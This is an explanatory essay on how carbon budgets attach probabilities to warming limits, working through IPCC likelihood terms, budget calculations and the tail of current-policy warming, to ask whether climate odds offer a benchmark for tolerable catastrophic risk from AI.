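# Probabilistic Climate Targets as a Benchmark for Tolerating Catastrophic Risk from AI

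## What it means to set a climate target with odds attached

A probabilistic climate target is a limit on global warming together with a chance of keeping to it. Governments mostly name only the temperature. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they undertook to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. Scientists add a probability when they calculate the remaining carbon budget, which is the net carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping warming below a stated level with a stated probability. They need the probability because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. One commonly used probability is 67 percent. *Climate Change 2021*, the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, includes the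 probability in its definition of the budget.

A climate target with a 67 percent chance of success has a 33 percent chance of failure, and no engineer could get a bridge or a reactor approved with those odds. British regulators consider it unacceptable for a nuclear plant to have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a member of the public per year of operation, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The American aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues convert to about one per 114,000 plane-years in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A one in three chance of failure looks reckless by comparison, but if governments plan around such odds for a danger as grave as climate change, does society already tolerate large odds of disaster?

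The question matters for deciding how much catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is acceptable, because answering yes would set a very permissive precedent. But the reasoning assumes that missing the limit means disaster, and that somebody has accepted the odds that scientists publish. Checking either assumption requires defining some terms.

### What counts as missing the limit

A warming level is how far the global average surface temperature, taken over about 20 years, exceeds its 1850–1900 average. The decade 2011–2020 was about 1.09 °C above that baseline. The IPCC's *Annex I*, the glossary to the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report, explains that the long averaging period removes the variation between individual years. A single year above 1.5 °C therefore does not mean that the world has passed the 1.5 °C level.

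Exceedance is warming above a stated level, by any amount. The 33 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C therefore covers both a world that settles at 2.1 °C and one that reaches 4 °C.

In ordinary English, "overshoot" means going past a mark. Over several assessments, however, the IPCC and the UN Environment Programme used terms such as "overshoot pathway" to include a later return, so a journalist using the dictionary sense could seem to be making a mistake. In *Practical guidance towards consistent use of overshoot terminology*, Rogelj, Pirani and colleagues (2026) recommend leaving the bare word its ordinary meaning and stating separately how high warming peaks and when it comes back down. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to use "exceedance" for the crossing alone and "overshoot" for an exceedance followed by a return below the level. The distinction also matters for the odds, because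 a target that gives a 50 percent chance of 1.5 °C in 2100 may allow warming to stay above 1.5 °C for decades first.

The tail is the low-probability, high-damage end of a distribution of outcomes. It matters to climate scientists because risk combines probability with consequence, so a rare outcome can dominate the total risk if it is bad enough. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) therefore urged authors to report on the tails, with numbers where possible. The IPCC lists ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming well beyond the projected range among the outcomes that nobody can rule out. Some of these could happen even if the temperature rises no more than expected, so the tail of damage is not the same as the tail of temperature. The IPCC's glossary definition of a "low-likelihood, high-impact"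 outcome also covers outcomes whose probability is "not well known", which is a weaker claim than saying that the probability is small.

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death or civilisational collapse. Exceeding a 2 °C limit need not be catastrophic, since warming of 2.1 °C would do only somewhat more damage than warming of 2 °C. Catastrophe also differs from extinction, because it could kill a large share of humanity and still leave survivors to rebuild. A 33 percent chance of exceeding the limit therefore means a smaller chance of catastrophe. How much smaller depends on how likely warming far above the limit is and what it would do to people.

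### How the IPCC uses the word "likely"

Much of the confusion about climate odds comes from everyday words that the IPCC uses in a technical sense. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the scale that matches these words to probabilities, and the Sixth Assessment Report kept it.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
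| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An outcome with a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely", because "likely" sets a minimum probability but no maximum. A statement that warming will "likely" stay below 2 °C is therefore compatible with a one-in-three chance of failure or a one-in-ten chance. A carbon budget sized for 67 percent, by contrast, fixes the probability at the bottom of the "likely" range. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* on cutting emissions (2022) also gives only a minimum when it labels one group of emission scenarios "limit warming to 2°C (>67%)". Readers who take every "likely" to mean a 33 percent chance of failure will overstate the risk in some of those scenarios.

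The IPCC rates the quality of the evidence separately from likelihood, using levels of "confidence" that run from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability.

Some documents print 66 percent and others 67, but both mean two-thirds, or 66.67 percent, with the decimals either dropped or rounded. The guidance to authors defines "likely" as 66 percent or more and "unlikely" as 33 percent or less, two figures that add up to 99 and make sense only as thirds with the decimals dropped. The columns of the IPCC's carbon-budget table, at 17, 33, 50, 67 and 83 percent, are one-sixth, one-third, one-half, two-thirds and five-sixths, rounded. changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* defines "likely" as a chance of two-thirds or more. Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming*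 gives ">66%" for the 2 °C category that the IPCC labels ">67%", and *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* has a 66 percent budget where the IPCC table has a 67 percent one. The difference is unimportant, and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy" in any case.

Restating a 67 percent chance of success as a 33 percent chance of failure is fair, and the same guidance encourages authors to consider giving both figures, because people judge a 10 percent chance of dying more harshly than the equivalent 90 percent chance of surviving. This framing effect accounts for part of the shock in the opening puzzle. Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention that readers may adjust what they take a likelihood word to mean according to how serious they think the consequences are. Someone who already thinks of 2 °C as the threshold for catastrophe will hear "33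 percent chance of failure" as a 33 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why a quantity of CO2 has a temperature

CO2 builds up in the atmosphere, so the warming it causes follows total emissions to date more closely than emissions in any one year. Warming rises almost linearly with that total, and the IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

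Climate targets have odds attached mainly because of that range. The same carbon budget could keep warming comfortably below the limit if the climate responds near the lower end, or push warming past it if the response is near the upper end. A budget with a 67 percent chance of success would keep warming below the limit across possible responses to which scientists assign about two-thirds of the total probability. Better odds require lower emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), for instance, gives 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C and only 30 billion for an 83 percent chance. The IPCC definition of a "1.5 °C pathway", reproduced in TIB Hannover's *IPCC Glossary* (2026), also specifies odds, requiring only an approximately one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C or returning to it by around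 2100.

### Target, forecast and tolerance

A target is the outcome one aims for, a forecast is the outcome one expects, and a risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a responsible body says it will bear, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. The three can differ widely for the same danger. A hospital might aim for no infections after surgery, expect a dozen a year, and have a rule to close the operating theatre if there are more than thirty. An outsider could learn how many infections the hospital will tolerate only from that rule.

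Climate targets and forecasts already disagree, and governments can expect to miss a target while still finding the miss intolerable. The 1.5 °C goal remains central to the Paris Agreement, yet Rogelj and colleagues report that scientists expect warming to exceed 1.5 °C within the next decade, if not in the next few years. At the 2025 UN climate conference, governments acknowledged the risk of exceeding 1.5 °C in a formal decision for the first time, and in the same decision they resolved to limit how far and for how long warming exceeds it.

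Campos and colleagues want a risk tolerance expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a numerical probability attached to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that an AI language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They also separate the tolerance from the measurable indicators that an organisation watches to stay within it. By that distinction, 2 °C looks more like an indicator than a tolerance, because it measures warming and not the harm that warming causes. Adding "with 67 percent probability" supplies the probability that a tolerance needs but not the severity.

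Some bodies accept risks without setting a numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues list other criteria in use: whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, whether the operator uses the best available technology, and whether the people exposed have consented. This complicates the search for a climate tolerance, since governments could have accepted a risk on grounds that don't involve a probability.

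One could also argue that conduct alone shows how much risk an actor tolerates. Campos and colleagues observe that AI developers who state no tolerance still define one implicitly through the safety measures they choose. By the same reasoning, governments that let emissions continue have shown how much climate risk they will tolerate. This argument is somewhat convincing for a single company that controls its own product, but less so for some 200 states, each of which may want lower emissions than they jointly produce. Failed coordination or neglect can lead to a bad collective outcome without anyone having judged the risk worth taking.

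### Why AI risk sends people to other precedents

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable. That year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies were defining such thresholds by what a model can do, with no clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no developer that had explicitly set the kind of risk tolerance they describe.

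A limit on acceptable risk is hard to set from within the field of AI. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, whereas aviation regulators can check their limits against a long record of flights. Even with a good estimate, somebody would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle the uncertainty in all of these. Other fields have argued over such trade-offs for decades. Using their norms as a benchmark also helps prevent developers from choosing a limit that their product happens to meet. Campos and colleagues therefore propose that developers may depart significantly from the norms of other industries but should justify doing so, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

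Climate change is an attractive precedent because it affects everybody, including people who gain little from the emissions and people not yet born, and advanced AI might do the same. A plane crash or a reactor accident mostly harms people within reach of it. But arguing from precedent is weak because people can choose the precedent that suits them. A developer who wants a loose standard can cite the one-in-three chance of missing 2 °C, while a critic who wants a strict one can cite one in a billion per flight-hour. These numbers differ by more than eight orders of magnitude and are in different units.

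### What a valid comparison has to settle

Using the climate odds as a benchmark for AI requires knowing which event they describe, how probable that event is, over what period and under which policy, who accepted the risk, and what reducing it would have cost.

A comparison with AI must first identify the event that the climate probability refers to, because the rest of the comparison depends on it. If the 33 percent is the chance of exceeding a temperature limit, the matching event for AI is the breach of some safety limit, not extinction. The chance of a climate catastrophe lies in the tail of the distribution of possible warming, and a carbon budget does not give it.

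Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power apply per hour or per year, whereas a carbon budget covers the whole time until net CO2 emissions reach zero. Spread evenly over 75 years, a one-in-three chance of missing the target comes to about 0.5 percent a year, still some fifty times the British ceiling for a nuclear plant, though for a very different event. This conversion is a little artificial because most of the 33 percent comes from a single unknown, the strength of the climate's response, which does not vary independently from year to year.

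The 67 percent chance of meeting the target holds only if the world stops emitting when the carbon budget runs out. If current policies continue, the chance of exceeding the target will be higher, and so will the chance of extreme warming (the current-policy tail). A benchmark for the risks society actually runs would have to start from those higher chances.

A published probability is weak evidence that anyone has accepted the risk. The IPCC's table also has a 17 percent column, and nobody takes it to mean that governments are content with an 83 percent chance of failure. Campos and colleagues would leave setting a tolerance to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes, so evidence of acceptance would be a decision by a responsible body that considered the odds and agreed to them.

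Even if such a body existed, the meaning of its agreement to the odds would depend on why it hadn't improved them. It might have declined to spend a little money, or the only way to improve them might have been to cut off energy that people needed.

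## Reading the odds in a carbon budget

The 67 percent probability attached to a carbon budget comes from a one-line calculation, which also shows how far the temperature would exceed the limit in the remaining third of cases. The size of that overshoot matters because a one-in-three chance of slightly exceeding a limit is a very different precedent for AI from a one-in-three chance of disaster.

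*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) contains the latest full set of carbon budgets. It is a yearly update that follows the IPCC's methods between IPCC assessments.

### The five inputs

A carbon budget converts the warming that remains before a limit into tonnes of CO2. The conversion needs five estimates.

Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Their estimate excludes natural fluctuations, but these made little difference, since observed warming over the decade was 1.26 °C.

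The second input is how much warming each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes, which is about 0.45 °C. This is called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE).

The planet might also keep warming after CO2 emissions reach zero, or it might cool slightly. Climate scientists call this change the zero emissions commitment. In *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (2023), Robin Lamboll and colleagues use a central estimate of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.19 °C in either direction.

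Non-CO2 warming is the further warming expected from everything else people emit. Methane and nitrous oxide heat the planet, while sulphur pollution forms particles that cool it by reflecting sunlight. Burning less fossil fuel reduces sulphur as well as CO2, which reveals some of the warming the particles had masked.

The last input covers Earth-system feedbacks not included in the other four, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost. Scientists express their effect in tonnes of CO2 and subtract it from the budget. Lamboll and colleagues use 26 billion tonnes per degree of further warming, with an uncertainty of 97 billion, so the feedbacks could enlarge the budget instead of shrinking it.

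Their formula combines the five, together with a correction for recent emissions:

Budget = (limit − warming to date − non-CO2 warming − warming after emissions stop) ÷ TCRE − feedbacks − recent emissions

Dividing the terms in the bracket by TCRE converts them from degrees to tonnes. The correction is needed because a ten-year average of warming reflects the middle of the decade, and people have emitted a good deal of CO2 since then.

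### The 1.5 °C budget worked through

For the 1.5 °C limit, Forster and colleagues subtract 1.24 °C of warming to date and 0.10 °C of expected non-CO2 warming. They assume no further warming after emissions stop. That leaves 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the remaining budget is about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the 2016–2025 decade.

The world emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and feedbacks account for another 7 billion. Subtracting these 220 billion leaves roughly 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, allowing for rounding in the inputs. Annual emissions are about 42 billion tonnes, so the remaining budget would last a little over three years.

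The remaining carbon budget is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can change it substantially. An error of 0.02 °C in warming to date changes the budget by about 44 billion tonnes, roughly a year of emissions. In 2025, the world emitted 42 billion tonnes, but the 1.5 °C budget stayed at 130 billion. According to Climate Change Tracker, the estimate of human-induced warming had risen by less than scientists expected, which offset nearly all of the year's emissions. The budget drops to 100 billion tonnes if it is calculated from observed warming instead of human-induced warming.

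Estimates of the remaining carbon budget for 2 °C differ proportionally less than those for 1.5 °C because the budget is larger. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions, of 170 billion tonnes for an even chance of 1.5 °C and 1,055 billion for an even chance of 2 °C. Forster and colleagues estimate 130 and 1,050 billion tonnes. The estimates differ by almost a third for the lower limit and by half a percent for the higher one. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the 1.5 °C budget at 150 billion tonnes.

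The calculation for 2 °C needs a larger non-CO2 term as well as a higher limit, because a 2 °C pathway includes smaller cuts to methane and nitrous oxide. The published 2 °C budget implies a non-CO2 term of about 0.18 °C. Reusing the 0.10 °C from the 1.5 °C case would overstate the budget by about 180 billion tonnes of CO2, or more than four years of emissions.

### How the figures have moved since 2021

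The IPCC used a version of this method in 2021 and calculated a budget of 494 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2020, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Two years later, Lamboll and colleagues recalculated the figure and got 247 billion.

Emissions in the meantime accounted for only 117 billion tonnes of that fall. Another 112 billion came from a new version of MAGICC, a simple climate model that the IPCC had used to estimate non-CO2 warming. Its developers had changed the record of past particle pollution that they calibrate it against. Adding a second simple model, FaIR, raised the budget by 59 billion tonnes, which several smaller changes partly offset. The same revisions reduced the 2 °C budget by less than a tenth, from 1,347 to 1,220 billion tonnes.

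Forster and colleagues give a similar account of the whole period since the IPCC's estimate, in which budgets have shrunk by about 370 billion tonnes. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that, and most of the rest comes from a higher estimate of how much warming will appear as particle pollution declines.

The 1.5 °C figures are therefore a poor choice for a benchmark, because a probability read from them may be out of date within a year for reasons unrelated to anyone's attitude to risk. The 2 °C figures are better suited.

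### How the probability enters

The calculation so far used the central estimate of TCRE, so it gives a budget with an even chance of success. Using other values of TCRE in the same formula gives budgets with other odds.

The top of the likely range for TCRE is 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. About a sixth of the probability lies beyond each end of the range, so the chance that the true value is 0.63 °C or lower is about five in six. At that value, the 0.16 °C left before the 1.5 °C limit corresponds to about 250 billion tonnes instead of 360 billion. Subtracting the same 220 billion leaves about 30 billion. If the world emits no more than that, it stays below 1.5 °C unless TCRE is higher than 0.63 °C, so the budget has an avoidance probability of about five in six, or 83 percent.

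For a two-in-three chance, the matching TCRE is about 0.53 °C and the budget is 80 billion tonnes.

Lamboll and colleagues drew 10 million random combinations of TCRE, warming after emissions stop, and feedbacks, and calculated a carbon budget from each. They then found the budgets that would have been small enough to stay within the temperature limit in 50, 66 and 90 percent of the combinations. The main results of Forster and colleagues account only for uncertainty in TCRE.

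### The price of better odds

Forster and colleagues give these budgets, in billions of tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026:

| Limit | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 480 | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7 °C | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2 °C | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

Each percentage is the chance of avoiding that level of warming, so the budgets get smaller from left to right. For 1.5 °C, there is hardly any budget left to give up for better odds. A 90 percent chance leaves 10 billion tonnes, or about three months of emissions.

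For 2 °C, there is still a real choice. The next table converts the budgets into years at 42 billion tonnes a year. This rate is a fair yardstick because total CO2 emissions grew by only 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The last column shows when emissions would have to reach net zero if they started falling immediately and in a straight line, based on figures from the supplement by Forster and colleagues.

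| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Budget (billion tonnes) | Years at current emissions | Net zero on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,050 | 25.0 | about 2075 |
| 67% | 860 | 20.5 | about 2066 |
| 83% | 690 | 16.4 | about 2058 |
| 90% | 600 | 14.3 | about 2054 |

Raising the chance of meeting the temperature target from 50 to 67 percent shrinks the carbon budget by 190 billion tonnes, or four and a half years of emissions. Going from 67 to 83 percent removes another 170 billion, and going from 83 to 90 percent removes another 90 billion. Across this range, each additional percentage point reduces the budget by 10 to 13 billion tonnes, roughly a quarter to a third of a year's emissions.

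Raising the chance of meeting the target from 67 to 90 percent would cut the chance of failure from one in three to one in ten. It would also shrink the carbon budget by 30 percent, from 860 to 600 billion tonnes of CO2, and bring the net-zero date forward by about 12 years. Whether the lower risk is worth this depends on what it costs to avoid a tonne of CO2. But people who emit the larger amount are accepting a one-in-three chance of failure, deliberately or not, and they could lower it by emitting less.

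The published budgets stop at a 90 percent chance of meeting the target, far below the probability of safety that regulators require for aircraft or reactors. Extending the same bell curve for TCRE to 99 percent gives a 2 °C budget of roughly 400 billion tonnes, about half the 67 percent budget. This figure deserves little trust because, as Lamboll and colleagues point out, the curve assigns a probability of just under 1 percent to a negative TCRE, which would mean that CO2 cools the planet. They consider this harmless for budgets between 50 and 90 percent but not for more extreme ones.

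### How far the failing third misses

The same figures also show how likely different levels of warming are if the world emits exactly 860 billion tonnes. That amount is the 67 percent budget for 2 °C and the 50 percent budget for 1.9 °C, so the median outcome is 1.9 °C. Forster and colleagues give budgets for every tenth of a degree between 1.5 and 2 °C, which is enough to work out most of the distribution.

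| Probability that warming stays at or below this level | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming after another 860 billion tonnes | 1.6 °C | 1.7 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.9 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.1 °C | 2.2 °C |

The last two values are extrapolations, because the published budgets end at 2 °C. In the 83 percent column, the budget is 690 billion tonnes at 2 °C and grows by about 130 billion per tenth of a degree, so it reaches 860 billion at about 2.13 °C. The 90 percent column grows by about 120 billion per tenth and reaches 860 billion at about 2.22 °C. The steps are even enough that extending them by a tenth or two of a degree is reasonably safe.

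Of the third of outcomes that exceed 2.0 °C, half therefore stay below about 2.1 °C, and roughly another fifth fall between 2.1 and 2.2 °C. Only the last ten percentage points of probability lie above 2.2 °C. If the bell curve for TCRE held that far out, the worst outcome in a hundred would be only about 2.4 °C.

The 33 percent chance of failure depends heavily on where the temperature limit is set. The same emissions would have a 50 percent chance of exceeding 1.9 °C and a 10 percent chance of exceeding 2.2 °C, but the physical danger would be the same whichever limit was used.

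A carbon budget of 860 billion tonnes has a different probability of exceeding each level of warming, and one in three is the probability for 2 °C only. A government that plans around this budget therefore can't be said to tolerate "a one-in-three risk" on that basis alone. A stricter budget of 600 billion tonnes gives a 90 percent chance of staying below 2 °C and about a 60 percent chance of staying below 1.8 °C, so the same policy can be described as having either "better odds" or "a lower target".

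### What the percentages leave out

This distribution may look narrow only because it leaves out most of what scientists don't know. The main budgets treat TCRE as uncertain and hold every other input at its central value.

Warming after emissions stop is the most important omission for anyone who wants good odds. Lamboll and colleagues tested raising its uncertainty from 0.19 °C to 0.3 °C while keeping its central value at zero. The budget for 2 °C fell by only 4 billion tonnes at 50 percent odds, but by 70 billion at 66 percent and 221 billion at 90 percent. Additional uncertainty widens the distribution but barely moves its middle, so it shrinks the budgets meant to be safest the most.

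Forster and colleagues publish an alternative set of budgets in their supplement that includes this uncertainty, at 0.19 °C. It also averages non-CO2 warming across MAGICC and FaIR, where the main budgets use MAGICC alone. In billions of tonnes:

| Limit and uncertainty included | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C, TCRE only | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.5 °C, wider uncertainty | 190 | 0 | −220 | −360 |
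| 2 °C, TCRE only | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |
| 2 °C, wider uncertainty | 1,090 | 830 | 580 | 440 |

The 67 percent budget for 2 °C, the figure people quote most, hardly changes, but the 90 percent budget shrinks by more than a quarter. Emitting 600 billion tonnes carries a 10 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C by the main figures and about an 18 percent chance by the wider ones.

Comparing budgets across publications is risky for the same reason. For a 90 percent chance of 2 °C, Lamboll and colleagues gave 500 billion tonnes in 2023, and the main figure from Forster and colleagues in 2026 was 600 billion. The figure rose even though the world kept emitting, because only the 2023 figure includes uncertainty about warming after emissions stop. The closest like-for-like comparison with the 2023 figure is the 440 billion in the supplement.

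Some of the 1.5 °C budgets in the wider set are negative. A negative budget means the world has already emitted too much to have the stated chance of staying below the limit, even if all CO2 emissions stopped today. To have that chance of ending up below 1.5 °C, people would have to remove CO2 from the air after an overshoot. The calculation assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it. Forster and colleagues think this likely holds for small amounts, but some model studies have found that it holds less well for large ones.

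Non-CO2 emissions differ from the other omissions because they depend on what people do as well as on physics. The 2 °C budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by 34 percent, nitrous oxide by 11 percent and sulphur dioxide by 66 percent. The 1.5 °C budgets assume methane falls by about half. Forster and colleagues estimate that cutting these emissions more or less than assumed can change a budget by around 200 billion tonnes in either direction.

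A shift of that size changes the odds considerably. Emitting 860 billion tonnes would give only a 50 percent chance of staying below 2 °C if the budgets were all 200 billion tonnes smaller, and about an 85 percent chance if they were 200 billion larger. The familiar 67 percent therefore depends on farmers, gas companies and governments making cuts they haven't yet made.

The budget also depends on how models represent the economy. When Lamboll and colleagues calculated the 1.5 °C budget separately for each combination of economic model and storyline about future society, the results ranged from 80 to 490 billion tonnes. They found no clear pattern in which combinations gave high or low values, so the average is probably not badly biased. However, the percentages do not reflect this spread.

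The budget also depends on the assumed shape of the TCRE curve. Replacing the symmetrical bell curve with one that has a longer upper tail raised the 50 percent budget for 2 °C by 105 billion tonnes and lowered the 90 percent budget by 8 billion.

Even so, the miss remains narrow under most of these corrections, which change the estimated warming by about a tenth of a degree. In the wider set of budgets, emitting 860 billion tonnes still gives median warming of about 1.9 °C, while the 83rd percentile rises from 2.1 to 2.2 °C and the 90th from 2.2 to 2.3 °C. A 200-billion-tonne shortfall caused by methane and other non-CO2 emissions is equivalent to about 0.09 °C at the central TCRE.

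If the world stopped emitting at 860 billion tonnes and the other inputs stayed near their central values, TCRE would have to be about 1.4 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes for warming to reach 3 °C. That is more than twice the top of its likely range. The world could reach 3 °C far more easily by emitting much more than the budget. At the central TCRE, extending the published budgets upwards puts 3 °C at very roughly 2,900 billion tonnes, or just under 70 years of emissions at the current rate.

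## Estimating the chance of extreme warming under current policy

The risk society runs depends on how much warming current policies will lead to, whereas carbon budgets assume that emissions will stop in time. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report of October 2026 projected 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies. A month later, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) from Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, projected 2.7 °C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C.

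The two headlines look like near-perfect agreement, but they measure different things.

### A ceiling and a midpoint

UNEP's 2.8 °C figure means that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying at or below that level by 2100. Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, notes that this leaves about a one-in-three chance of a hotter outcome and a 10 percent chance of more than 3.4 °C. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, accordingly wrote of warming "being kept below 2.8°C" in a thread on its findings (Rogelj, 2026). The 3 °C headline figure in the 2023 edition used the same 66 percent convention, according to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Emissions Gap Report*.

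Climate Action Tracker's headline is a median, so warming is as likely to end up above 2.7 °C as below it.

Comparing the two requires a median for UNEP. UNEP gives a 66 percent chance of staying below 2.8 °C and a 90 percent chance of staying below 3.4 °C. A bell curve through those two points has a median of about 2.5 °C, and a curve with a longer upper tail has one nearer 2.6 °C. Climate Action Tracker therefore projects slightly more warming than UNEP, even though UNEP's headline figure is higher. Charts that compare headline figures, such as SRM360's *Longer-term emissions projections under current policies*, which covers five sets of projections, can mislead readers about which source is more pessimistic.

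The UNEP and Climate Action Tracker estimates are not fully independent, since UNEP uses some of Climate Action Tracker's data. Small changes from year to year also mean little. UNEP lowered its current-policy figure from 3.1 to 2.8 °C in 2025, but a third of that drop came from changes in method, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Climate Action Tracker's latest figure is 0.1 °C higher than the year before, mostly because of updated historical data and refined projections. The longer trend is more informative. Projections were 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

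### From the published odds to the chance of 4 °C

Neither headline gives the chance of extreme warming. A natural level to consider is 4 °C, which was once part of a British rule for choosing a climate target. The obvious way to estimate its probability is to extrapolate the published odds to higher temperatures.

The 2025 edition of UNEP's report estimated that, under current policies, the world has a 0 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C of warming, an 8 percent chance of staying below 2 °C and an 80 percent chance of staying below 3 °C. If warming follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the last two figures determine its mean and standard deviation. The 8 percent point lies 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, and the 80 percent point lies 0.84 above it. The points are therefore 2.25 standard deviations apart, and also 1 °C apart, so one standard deviation is about 0.45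 °C and the mean is about 2.63 °C. Warming of 4 °C is then 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.1 percent.

But the published odds are also consistent with distributions other than the normal. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of warming is normally distributed, which makes the upper tail longer. A log-logistic distribution has a similar shape but an even heavier upper tail. Fitted to the same two points, the lognormal gives a 0.7 percent chance of exceeding 4 °C and the log-logistic gives 1.6 percent, sixteen times the chance under the normal distribution.

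UNEP's headline can't settle which curve is right. All three put the 66 percent level at 2.8 °C, exactly where UNEP had it.

The two points from the 2026 report lie further up the distribution, so they give a little more information about the tail. The table compares the results, which illustrate how much the shape of the curve matters. Neither UNEP nor anyone else has published these results as forecasts.

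| Curve | Above 4 °C, from the 2025 points | Above 4 °C, from the 2026 points | Above 5 °C, from the 2026 points | Above 6 °C, from the 2026 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% | under 0.0001% |
| Lognormal | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| Log-logistic | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The estimated chance of exceeding 4 °C rises with the 2026 points, even though the headline estimate stayed at 2.8 °C. This is because UNEP's 90 percent level for 2026 is 3.4 °C, while the 2025 curves put it at 3.2 or 3.3 °C. The difference of 0.1 or 0.2 °C could reflect a change of method or rounding. If the unrounded 2026 values are between 2.75 and 2.85 °C for the headline estimate and between 3.35 and 3.45 °C for the 90 percent level, the three curves give a chance of 0.8 to 3.9 percent.

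There is some reason to discount the normal curve. Fitted to the 2026 points, it implies a 23 percent chance of staying below 2 °C, nearly three times what UNEP gave a year earlier with the same headline figure. The two skewed curves imply 12 to 14 percent, which is closer to UNEP's estimate. Without the normal curve, the chance of 4 °C is very roughly 1 to 4 percent. For 6 °C, even the two skewed curves differ by a factor of almost twenty, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Choosing well would require knowing what could cause such warming.

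### How strongly the climate could respond

Much of the chance of extreme warming comes from uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere. In 2021, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. It had only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C.

The range extends further above 3 °C than below it, and the geophysicists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker gave a well-known explanation in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007). Doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If such feedbacks return a fraction *f* of any warming as further warming, the total is

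Sensitivity = 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − *f*)

When *f* is 0.6, sensitivity is 3 °C. Lowering *f* to 0.5 reduces sensitivity by 0.6 °C, but raising *f* to 0.7 increases it by 1 °C, and at 0.8 sensitivity reaches 6 °C. Even a symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces a skewed uncertainty about warming, which is another reason to prefer the skewed curves.

A high climate sensitivity has become harder to defend since the IPCC's 2013 assessment, which gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Much of the case against it comes from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), in which Sherwood and colleagues combined studies of individual feedbacks, the warming observed since the nineteenth century, and evidence from ancient climates. A very high sensitivity would have to fit all three, and it fits the ancient climates particularly badly, because the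 planet would have cooled more during ice ages than it apparently did. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), Cooper and colleagues tightened that constraint by accounting for how ice sheets changed the pattern of ocean cooling. They estimated only about a 5 percent chance of a sensitivity above 4.1 °C.

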